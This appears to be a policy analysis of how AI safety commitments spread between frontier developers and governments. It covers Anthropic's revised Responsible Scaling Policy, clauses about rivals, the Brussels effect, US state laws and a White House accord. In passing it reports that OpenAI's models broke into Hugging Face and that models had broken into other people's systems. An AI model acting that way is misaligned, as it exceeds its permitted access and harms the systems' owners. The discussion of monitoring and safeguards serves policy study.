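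It judged that the other two had mostly failed. The thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and its results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth.

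The failures matter for the race to the top because Anthropic had hoped that a threshold would act as an alarm, after which other companies and governments would accept burdens they had previously refused. In the model, an alarm would raise r for everyone and perhaps add a penalty for staying out. Without a clear alarm, the payoffs did not change and the safeguards remained expensive. As an example of such safeguards, Anthropic cites research by the think tank RAND, which ranks security by the strength of the attacker it could stop. RAND considers its highest level, Security Level 5, currently impossible to achieve.

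Anthropic was assessing its own policy, and it counted as successes some developments that METR and governments also worked for. Its admissions of failure are more credible because it had no obvious reason to invent them, although they also helped justify the changes it was about to make.

### Clauses about rivals

Exceptions for rivals predate 2026. Williams and Freund trace Anthropic's to a footnote in its 2023 policy, which allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, broadened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

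Google DeepMind also acknowledged in its February 2025 framework that its protections might depend on what others in the field did. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

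These clauses make sense in the model because they reduce d, the loss from adopting alone. A company loses less if it can drop its most demanding promise when a rival does not match it. With r at 3 and c at 2 as before, cutting d from 4 to 2 lowers the threshold for p from 0.75 to 0.5, and cutting it to 1 removes the threshold, so more companies will adopt. But the promise is then weakest when a rival behaves recklessly, which is when it matters most. Outsiders may also trust it less, which would lower r.

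OpenAI's conditions limit how much it can reduce its safeguards under the clause. It must stay more protective than the rival, so it cannot drop all the way to the rival's level, but it could still make quite a large reduction if the rival is very careless. The condition about overall risk is stricter, though OpenAI makes the assessment itself.

### Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to keeping the risk of its own models acceptable whatever others did, apart from the clause about rivals. Version 3 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, built that exception into its structure. It has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it recommends to the whole industry.

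Anthropic commits to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. For models that could automate the work of its research staff, it recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's Security Level 4, which would protect model weights from theft by state-level attackers. On its own, Anthropic promises security research projects, better monitoring of its AI development and published reports.

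Anthropic argues that society faces the combined risk from all developers. If careful developers paused while careless ones went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on rivals:

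- If it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will delay if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it can.
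- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The term "highly capable" covers only models that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security.

The condition that every relevant competitor make a strong safety argument is hard to meet. If there were five such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of making one, all five would do so only about 33% of the time. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they had, and it acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

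According to Williams and Freund, the main change is in where Anthropic starts. It used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones, which it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two policies have much the same result if everyone knows what rivals are doing. If nobody knows, the strong safeguards stay in place under the old policy, but the weaker ones stay under the new policy.

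### A broken promise or an honest one?

Critics saw the new version as a breach of faith. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026) that people had relied on the old commitments when deciding whether to support the company. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, telling a critic of the original policy that its conditions for a pause were very clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, told Mowshowitz's readers that Anthropic employees had assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

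Anthropic's new policy is looser than the old one, even though, as its defenders say, the old commitments were always conditional because of the clause about rivals. Mowshowitz points out that this clause applied when another developer had passed a dangerous threshold or was about to. Under the new policy, Anthropic can be the first to pass one without the safeguards it recommends to the industry, unless it has clear evidence that it is ahead or that every competitor has good safety.

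Honesty is a stronger defence of the change. Williams and Freund, who at first reacted negatively, set out three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which it believed would make it lose its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its model added little risk even if it added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Mowshowitz also thinks announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but he does not think the announcement undoes the harm of breaking it.

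The old policy also gave Anthropic's staff an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could force a pause. The ambiguous evidence on biology left plenty of room for that conclusion. Version 3 replaces the lost commitments with two documents. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public, nonbinding goals. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, estimates the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally, and explains the company's decisions to go ahead. Williams and Freund think these documents add a lot of transparency, but they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

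They also think Anthropic could have kept more commitments that do not depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. They argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can work, it should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

Mowshowitz worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse, as did Williams and Freund. Under the model, the damage it could do depends on how much rivals gain when Anthropic holds back. If they gain little, Anthropic's promise to pause made them more willing to promise the same, and withdrawing it made them less willing. If they gain most of what Anthropic would lose, the promise never gave them a reason to follow, and withdrawing it did little harm. In arguing for version 3, Anthropic described something close to the second case. That fits awkwardly with the claim that the original policy started a race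 to the top, unless companies were only racing to adopt its less demanding parts.

In April 2026, in version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it may consider a pause even where the appendix does not call for one.

### What rivals did next

Google DeepMind revised its framework on 17 April 2026, less than eight weeks after Anthropic. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes a higher security standard for misuse risks, with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, and judges the update an improvement overall, despite a thin section on governance. So the next company to make a major revision did not use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken its own framework, at least on security. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's influence, because Google DeepMind may have settled most of the text before February.

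OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and in May published a separate document for its legal duties, as Anthropic had already done. In June, The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reported that OpenAI wanted an international body that could slow AI development, days after Anthropic had called for the option to pause.

The clearest test came in August, when OpenAI concluded that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that its framework calls Critical. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. It also required a new monitoring system for its most capable training runs. The system checks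 every token (a small piece of text) that a model produces and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds roughly 20% to the computing the runs need.

OpenAI did this without any promise from its rivals. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that Anthropic had said a few days earlier that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios called this a reversal of the two companies' usual roles.

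The episode counts against the most pessimistic reading of the model, in which no company makes a sacrifice unless its rivals do. But the sacrifice was limited, since Astra was OpenAI's flagship by mid-October. OpenAI was also concerned about more than its reputation, because its models had just broken into Hugging Face and it had reason to fear another breach. A company willing to pause for weeks to protect itself may still refuse to pause for months to protect everyone. OpenAI also responded by starting to rewrite the framework that had called for the safeguards, saying it no longer suited the company's models. The rewrite could strengthen or weaken the thresholds. In July, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had recommended that OpenAI make the thresholds measurable and remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisers.

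OpenAI's monitoring system is a test of Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguard. Anthropic would have to decide whether the system is significantly better than its own and whether it could run something similar for about the same cost. If Anthropic matched the system and said it did so because of this promise, that would be better evidence of a race to the top than any of the frameworks published since 2023.

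By the end of November, OpenAI was asking for shared rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's argument that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and notes that OpenAI described its own pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each threshold before going further. OpenAI has not yet specified where the first threshold would be or what a company would have to show to pass it.

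## Coercion: laws, market access and political pressure

Under coercion, a developer that would not adopt a costly safeguard alone may adopt it because a government penalises every developer that goes without it. The pressure comes from a more powerful body, which can be a government acting on companies, a national government acting on its states, or the government of a large market acting on everyone who wants to sell there.

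### Grades of coercion

Coercion varies with what the powerful body can do to someone who refuses.

- Under a legal command, refusing breaks the law. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order even covered the company's own foreign employees, as Chen (2026), in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, reported.
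- Under a condition on money or market access, refusing is legal but costs a contract, a grant or the right to sell.
- Under pressure without formal power, the powerful body only asks, but the other side has reason to think that refusing will cost it something.

A law can bind domestic companies outright but apply to foreign companies only if they enter the market. For example, a French developer has to obey the EU's AI Act, while an American developer can avoid it by staying out of Europe.

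A useful test of whether informal pressure is coercive is whether the company would have done the same if the body asking could not penalise it. Without such a limit, every public appeal would count as coercion. Two requests in September 2026 show the difference. On 22 September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. Neither request had legal force, but the White House could do far more than most of the 21 countries to penalise an American developer that refused.

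### The Brussels effect

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to shape markets outside its borders. Companies have to meet EU rules to sell in Europe, and they often apply the same rules everywhere because one standard is cheaper than two. Apple, for example, moved iPhones to the USB-C charging port worldwide in 2023, after the EU passed a law requiring it for phones sold in Europe.

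The company's decision has two parts. Let V be the profit it makes in the EU, k the cost of complying there, e the extra cost of extending the rule to all its other customers, and s the extra cost of running separate versions. The company stays in Europe if

V > k + min(e, s)

and, having stayed, applies the rule worldwide if e < s. Suppose that V is 10, k is 3, e is 2 and s is 4. The company stays and extends the rule, at a total cost of 5. If s falls to 1, it stays but keeps a special European version. If s is still 4 but V falls to 4, it leaves.

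Under the Brussels effect, a company complies with EU rules in Europe because it is coerced, since the EU penalizes selling there without complying. When the company follows the same rules elsewhere, it does so to save money, not because anyone requires it to. This second step is closer to a side effect of coercion than to competition in the usual sense, because the saving doesn't depend on what the company's rivals do.

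Bradford treats the Brussels Effect on other countries' laws separately from its effect on companies' conduct. A company that already follows an EU rule at home is at a disadvantage against local rivals that don't, so it has a reason to lobby its own government to impose the rule on them too. But a government may also copy an EU law because it admires the EU or has studied the law's results, so the similarity between the two laws is weak evidence of why the government adopted its own. A company can also follow an EU rule worldwide without any other government changing its law.

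The EU can also put pressure on foreign governments directly. Its data protection law makes it easiest for companies to send personal data to countries whose own laws the European Commission judges adequate, which gives other governments a reason to pass laws the EU would accept. The AI Act has no similar test of other countries' AI laws.

### The conditions, applied to AI

Bradford lists five conditions for the effect on companies. Frontier AI meets some of them better than others.

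| Condition | Why it matters | Frontier AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A large market | Leaving must cost more than complying | Met for the big American developers |
| Capacity to regulate | Companies must expect officials to notice and punish a breach | Uncertain, since the Commission's power to fine these developers dates only from August 2026 |
| Strict rules | If another market is stricter, companies will build to that market's rules | Mostly met, though Illinois is stricter on audits |
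| Targets that cannot move | A company must not be able to escape by relocating | Met, since the act applies to models on the EU market wherever the developer is based |
| No cheap way to separate markets | Separate versions must cost more than one strict version | Met for training and security, much less so for release |

CSIS found that the EU's rules covered more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law. The AI Act places its heaviest duties on models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models were above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen were between the two thresholds. By those estimates, the EU threshold covered about six times as many models.

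A law's effect abroad depends most on whether developers can separate their markets. This is hard during training, because a developer trains a model once and stores one set of weights, and the results of a dangerous-capability test apply to that model in every country. If the EU requires such a test, American users benefit too. Markets are easier to separate at release, because a developer can withhold a product from particular countries. In 2024, Meta kept its image-capable Llama models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable European regulation.

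When the American government issued its June order, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Sorting users by nationality is harder than sorting them by country, and the company presumably had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so a rule about foreign users affected the others too. This is the mechanism Bradford described, except that the rule came from Washington.

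It is harder to show that the EU has changed what developers do. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, three months before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act and almost two years before its duties for general-purpose models began. Companies may have acted in anticipation of the law. A better test is a practice that only the EU demands. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which explains how developers can comply with the act, requires them to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, while the American state laws do not. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, about two months after the final code appeared, which is consistent with the Brussels effect. But Google DeepMind had already been studying manipulation, and OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework in April 2025, when drafts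 of the code were already public.

The separate documents that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for their legal duties suggest that the paperwork, at least, is easy to keep apart.

### Did the state laws come from Europe?

CSIS argues that the frontier AI rules on both sides of the Atlantic evolved together between late 2023 and 2025, with the same companies, academics and advocacy groups taking part in each place. It concludes that the rules probably did not spread from Brussels. In its view, the earliest influential text was the American executive order of October 2023. Most state bills still use the order's threshold as their reference point, and the EU's negotiators used it as a benchmark.

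The texts mostly support this. All three enacted state laws use the executive order's training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and none uses the EU's 10²⁵. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed a shutdown duty on developers and separate duties on the owners of computing clusters. EU legislators never considered either idea, and experts told CSIS that a bill like SB 1047 would probably not have been introduced in Europe.

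European rules may also have influenced California's SB 53. A draft of the bill would have required the state's attorney general to report on whether smaller developers also posed a catastrophic risk and to propose how to cover them. This was a weaker version of the European AI Office's power to place smaller models under its strictest rules, and legislators dropped it. California's fifteen-day deadline for reporting most incidents also matches the longest deadline in the EU's code. However, drafters could easily have chosen fifteen days on their own, and the code has no equivalent to California's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger.

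The finding does not rule out a Brussels effect on companies. CSIS compared texts, and a developer could follow EU rules worldwide without affecting the wording of any American statute.

### South Korea as a possible follower

South Korea's AI law is a more likely case of European influence. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, four months after the EU's AI Act entered into force, and the Korean law took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's act, it covers AI across the whole economy and puts extra duties on uses that could seriously affect people's lives or rights, which it calls "high-impact" and the EU calls "high-risk". Both laws also require some foreign companies to appoint a local representative.

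But the Korean law has no list of banned uses, one of the best-known parts of the EU's law. The decree that implements it applies safety duties to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the US government chose. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the Korean government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Korea's law looks like what Dolowitz and Marsh call combination, since its structure resembles the EU's and its threshold resembles that of the United States. Korea may have chosen the higher threshold to follow the United States, or to spare its own developers, whose models were smaller. The evidence for coercion is weak. The EU did not make access to its market depend on Korea passing such a law, and a government under pressure to match the AI Act would probably have set larger fines. Emulation and learning are both more likely,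 and the records of the Assembly's debates might show which one mattered.

### Washington against the states

Pressure can also stop a practice from spreading. State bans on local smoking rules did this very effectively, and the Trump administration has tried to stop state AI laws from spreading in a similar way, with weaker tools.

A president can't repeal a state law. Congress can override one, but in 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. The administration then used what it controlled. CSIS describes the steps:

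- In July 2025, *America's AI Action Plan* recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding, and that the Federal Communications Commission look into whether state rules obstruct its work.
- In December 2025, an executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal money for states whose AI laws it considered "onerous".
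- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress again for a light national law that would override the states.

The order combines different degrees of coercion. The limits on funding make money conditional. The task force tries to obtain a legal command from the courts, and until it wins a case it is only a threat.

The threat didn't stop New York's governor from signing the RAISE Act later in December, or Illinois from enacting its law seven months afterwards. The contrast with tobacco makes sense, because a city could not enforce a forbidden smoking law, whereas a state law that defies the December order remains valid unless a court decides otherwise. The administration may also have thought these particular laws weren't worth opposing strongly. CSIS points out that the *Action Plan* shares several aims with the state laws, such as testing frontier models for national security risks.

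The order may have worked better in ways that are hard to observe. A legislature that shelved an AI bill for fear of losing federal money would leave no law to count. The order may also have made state laws more alike, since a governor worried about a lawsuit has a reason to prefer duties that another state already imposes. New York's final text moved towards California's at about this time, but the industry was also lobbying for changes, and there is no public evidence that fear of a lawsuit played a part.

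### The dispute over British testing

The administration has had more success with companies. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reported to have found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House then considered requiring a government review before developers released such models, but its June order only invited companies to give the government early access. The administration also issued the order to cut off foreign users that month, so it used legal force to restrict models but left testing voluntary.

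*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's report that the request about Britain's institute came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners, and also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic appeared to have agreed. It had not given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it described as available only to a set of American organisations, and said it was working with the government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the British institute.

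Seventeen days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. Developers could again share models with Britain before release, according to a Reuters account of the Telegraph's report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

The security reason is plausible. A model that finds vulnerabilities in widely used software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them, so a government would want to test it first. But the delay can remove most of the value of an outside test. If a developer plans to release a model three weeks after it is ready and the American review takes two, the British testers have one week left. The British institute is also much larger than its American counterpart, so during the delay the model probably got shallower testing than it otherwise would have, or none.

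British testing was voluntary, so a company could stop giving access when a more powerful government asked, without breaking a promise. A British law requiring access might have made it harder for Anthropic to agree to such a request, but it would also have put the company between two governments with opposite demands.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has four layers of control. Donald Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. However, Mascellino notes that the measures could still be turned into law later, and that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set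 standards.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to several on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
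| End of 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical controls on its models |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic company standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The last item is the weakest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet. The auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work, and it is unclear whether they will publish anything.

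These commitments are legally voluntary, but every signatory depends on the government for something. Nvidia needs export licences to sell its best chips in some countries. The other signatories sell to federal agencies, or would like to, and the June order had shown how quickly the government could close a foreign market. Anthropic had the most reason to be careful. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk in February, after Amodei objected that the military might use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a judge in California had found the label to be "unlawful retaliation". But on 25 September, four days before the accord, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different rule. The ruling lets the Pentagon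 keep removing Anthropic's models from its systems and barring them from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Pressure was arguably not the main reason for signing. Companies made similar promises to the White House in 2023, when the government had not punished any of them. Amodei wanted the accord to go further. OpenAI and Anthropic had stayed out of the industry's campaign against the Illinois audit law. After months of reports about their models breaking into other people's systems, the companies also had their own reasons to promise something in September, and they may have preferred a promise to a law.

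Anthropic's record in 2026 also shows that pressure alone does not settle what a company will do.

| What the government wanted | Grade | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| Looser limits on military use of its models (February) | Condition on defence contracts | Refused, and went to court |
| No access for foreign nationals (June) | Legal command | Complied, while disputing the reason |
| No early access for British testers (September) | Pressure without formal power | Appears to have complied |
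| Safety teams, auditors and board review (September) | Pressure without formal power, at most | Signed, and called it a start |

Anthropic refused the demand that conflicted most with its stated principles and accepted a mere request that required little sacrifice. The strength of the coercion is therefore a poor guide to whether a company will comply, unless one also knows how much the company objects to what the government wants.

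The government's power probably helps to explain why six rivals signed the accord on the same day and then accepted the same deadlines. It explains less of the accord's content, most of which the companies had already accepted in some form. A company that refused the accord would provide better evidence. If it kept winning contracts and export licences as before, the accord would look voluntary.

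### Adoption and depth

Coercion is good at producing whatever the enforcer can see. A company has a financial reason to do something that a rule requires if

p × F > c

where p is the chance that the enforcer catches a failure, F is the penalty and c is the cost of doing the thing properly. Take an imaginary developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion, and suppose that it has a 10% chance of being caught.

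| Rule | Maximum fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue, here $600 million | $60 million |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $100,000 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | About $20,000 | About $2,000 |
| White House accord | None | None |

If thorough testing costs $5 million a year, only the EU's fine would be large enough to justify it. The figures exaggerate the EU's advantage because regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. But the EU can also restrict a model or withdraw it from its market, which may worry a developer more than the fine does. A developer will also consider lawsuits, its reputation and the risk of stricter laws. Breaking the accord carries some risk too, since a president who feels let down has other ways to respond.

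A high fine does not help much if nobody can tell good work from bad. If the chance of being caught were 1% instead of 10%, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to justify spending the same $5 million. Anyone will be able to see on 1 January whether a company has publicly named an auditor, so most of the six companies will probably have one. Audits are difficult to enforce because it is much harder to see whether the auditor has full access to the company's models and logs, and enough staff to use it.

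The nearest precedent is the set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which included testing their models internally and externally and protecting their model weights. *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records that the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered the same issues. Commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang (2025) scored sixteen signatories on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their commitments. The average score was a little over half. For protecting model weights it was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A company that scored zero had disclosed nothing publicly. It may have had good security that it preferred not to describe, but outsiders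 could not tell, and no penalty followed.

The accord's one advantage over Illinois law is speed, since its signatories are due to hire outside auditors a year before the state requires them to in January 2028. But the state requirement carries penalties and will still apply if a president loses interest. If the companies keep the same auditors for both, the access and publication terms those auditors negotiate this winter could become the starting point for the state's required audits.

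## How practices pass from companies into law and back

Vertical diffusion is the spread of a practice between levels of authority. A practice can move up, as when a legislature requires what companies already do, or down, as when companies adopt a government's recommendation. If the audit terms that companies settle under the White House accord later shape practice in Illinois, that will be an example.

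Adopting a practice locally can make a higher level of government less likely to adopt it, a problem that doesn't arise when practices spread between equals. A city's smoking ban solves part of the problem its state would otherwise face, while one state's ban does nothing about smoke in the state next door. A company's promise might likewise solve part of the problem facing a legislature, and so make a law less likely.

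### Snowballs and pressure valves

*Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden, 2006) describes two ways that city smoking restrictions could affect the chance of a state law. In a snowball effect, each city's restrictions make a state law more likely, because legislators can see that such a law works and that voters accept it, and because restaurant owners who fear losing customers to the next town want the same rule everywhere. In a pressure valve effect, each city's restrictions make a state law less likely, because the people who most wanted restrictions already have them where they live and stop campaigning.

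The study used event history analysis on all 50 states from 1975 to 2000. It recorded when each state first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and the sale of cigarettes outside their original packs. The main variable was the share of the state's population living in cities that already had the same law. The model also allowed for neighbouring states' laws, federal pressure, lobbying, tobacco production and the politics of the state government.

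On average, city laws had no detectable effect. That could mean that states ignored their cities, or that snowballs and pressure valves cancelled out. To find out which, Shipan and Volden let the effect vary with the professionalism of the state legislature, an index based on legislators' pay, staff and time in session. The estimated effect of city laws on the log odds of a state law was

−4.54 + 14.03 × professionalism

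which is negative below an index of about 0.32 and positive above it. With an index of zero, each extra percentage point of the population under city laws lowered the odds of a state law by about 4%. At 0.5, roughly Michigan's score, it raised them by about 2.5%. The pressure valve was stronger in just over half the states, and in about a third the two nearly balanced.

The estimates for restaurants, which use legislators' pay as the measure of professionalism, show how large the difference could be.

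| Legislators' annual pay (in 2000 dollars) | Yearly chance of a state law with no city laws | Yearly chance with half the population under city laws |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% | Near zero |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

Shipan and Volden's explanation is that full-time legislators with staff have the time to study what cities have done and the ambition to take credit for it, whereas part-time legislators treat a problem that cities have dealt with as solved. The effect of city laws also depended on lobbies. City laws made a state law more likely where health groups were among the state's ten most influential lobbies, and less likely where they were not in the top twenty. The finding about lobbies is weaker, because it held only for cigarette sales when Shipan and Volden analysed the three policies separately.

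### Did company frameworks help or hinder legislation?

Company safety frameworks could make legislation more or less likely. They could show legislators that a duty is feasible, supply wording for it, and give the companies that already comply a reason to want their rivals bound by it. They could also persuade legislators that companies are already handling the problem and no law is needed.

California's SB 53 looks like an example of the snowball effect. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure Based on Recommendations*, a press release of 9 July 2025, presents the bill as a way to create a level playing field by codifying developers' voluntary commitments. As in the restaurant owner's argument, a company that already publishes a framework gains little from publishing it alone, but it loses less to rivals if the law makes them publish one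 too. The conditions that Shipan and Volden identified also held. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois are among the best paid in the country, and in California organised advocates sponsored the bill. But three states are too few to show that these conditions explain the outcome.

At the national level, companies' promises may have eased the pressure to legislate. Leading developers made promises to the White House in 2023 and again in 2026, and Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. Britain has not passed one either. But the promises explain this inaction only if legislators would have acted without them, and both governments had other reasons to hold back, such as the fear of driving away investment.

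Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 four months after sixteen companies had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks. If those promises had reduced the demand for a law, he might have cited them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which reproduces much of his veto message, he objected instead that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored how developers used them. He also wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted". This is only modest evidence against the idea that voluntary promises reduce pressure for legislation, because a governor doesn't have to give all his reasons.

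Both effects may have occurred, on different parts of the law. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. Frameworks may have made it easier to require what companies were already doing and harder to justify anything more. But lobbying alone could produce the same pattern, since companies oppose new burdens more strongly than familiar ones.

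State AI laws may now be shaping federal legislation. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which CSIS describes as built around the same core duties as the state laws. The draft would also stop states from regulating AI development for three years.

### From company documents to the EU code and SB 53

EU legislators began with four broad duties for the most advanced models: evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. They left the details to independent experts, who wrote the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary. California legislators instead started with what companies were already doing and made it a legal duty.

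The table follows the main elements of company frameworks into the code and into SB 53 after its last amendments.

| Element of company frameworks | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached | Developer describes how it sets and assesses its own |
| Safeguards | Must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them | Developer describes how it applies them |
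| Security for model weights | Must protect against at least insiders and capable criminal groups | Developer describes its practices |
| Conditions for halting | Developer proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable | Developer describes how it reviews its assessments before deployment |
| Elicitation | Developer reports how it elicited the model's abilities | No mention |
| Accountability | Suggested structure includes an executive who monitors risk management and does not also run research or products | Developer describes its internal governance |
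| Updates | Assessment at least every 12 months | Review at least once a year, with reasons for any major change published within 30 days |

SB 53 requires a developer to describe what it does and then follow that description. The code more often specifies what the developer must do, though the developer still judges which risks are acceptable.

The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 both add duties that are not in METR's list of common framework elements. Under the code, developers must estimate when they will reach the next risk tier. They must also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. Independent evaluators get access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and developers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by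 more than 30 business days. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

SB 53 does not require companies to keep the hardest promise in their frameworks, which is to stop if safeguards are inadequate. Sixteen companies made that promise at Seoul. Anthropic kept it in April 2026 when it limited Mythos to a small group of vetted organisations. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to do so, and that another company might have decided differently.

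The code and SB 53 also omit the clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if a rival is careless. The code's rule on when to proceed has no such exception. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public, but only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model. A rival's reckless release therefore doesn't make the next model count as safe. The code does drop its security requirements for any model less capable than one that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

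### Who writes the rules?

On 7 July 2025 Anthropic published a transparency framework for the largest developers, which it wanted legislators to enact at state, federal or international level. Under the proposal, developers would publish a safety framework and whistleblowers would be protected. CSIS compared the proposal with six state bills, the EU code and the Seoul commitments, and judged it and the Seoul commitments the lightest of the nine. Anthropic's proposal was the only one without security measures.

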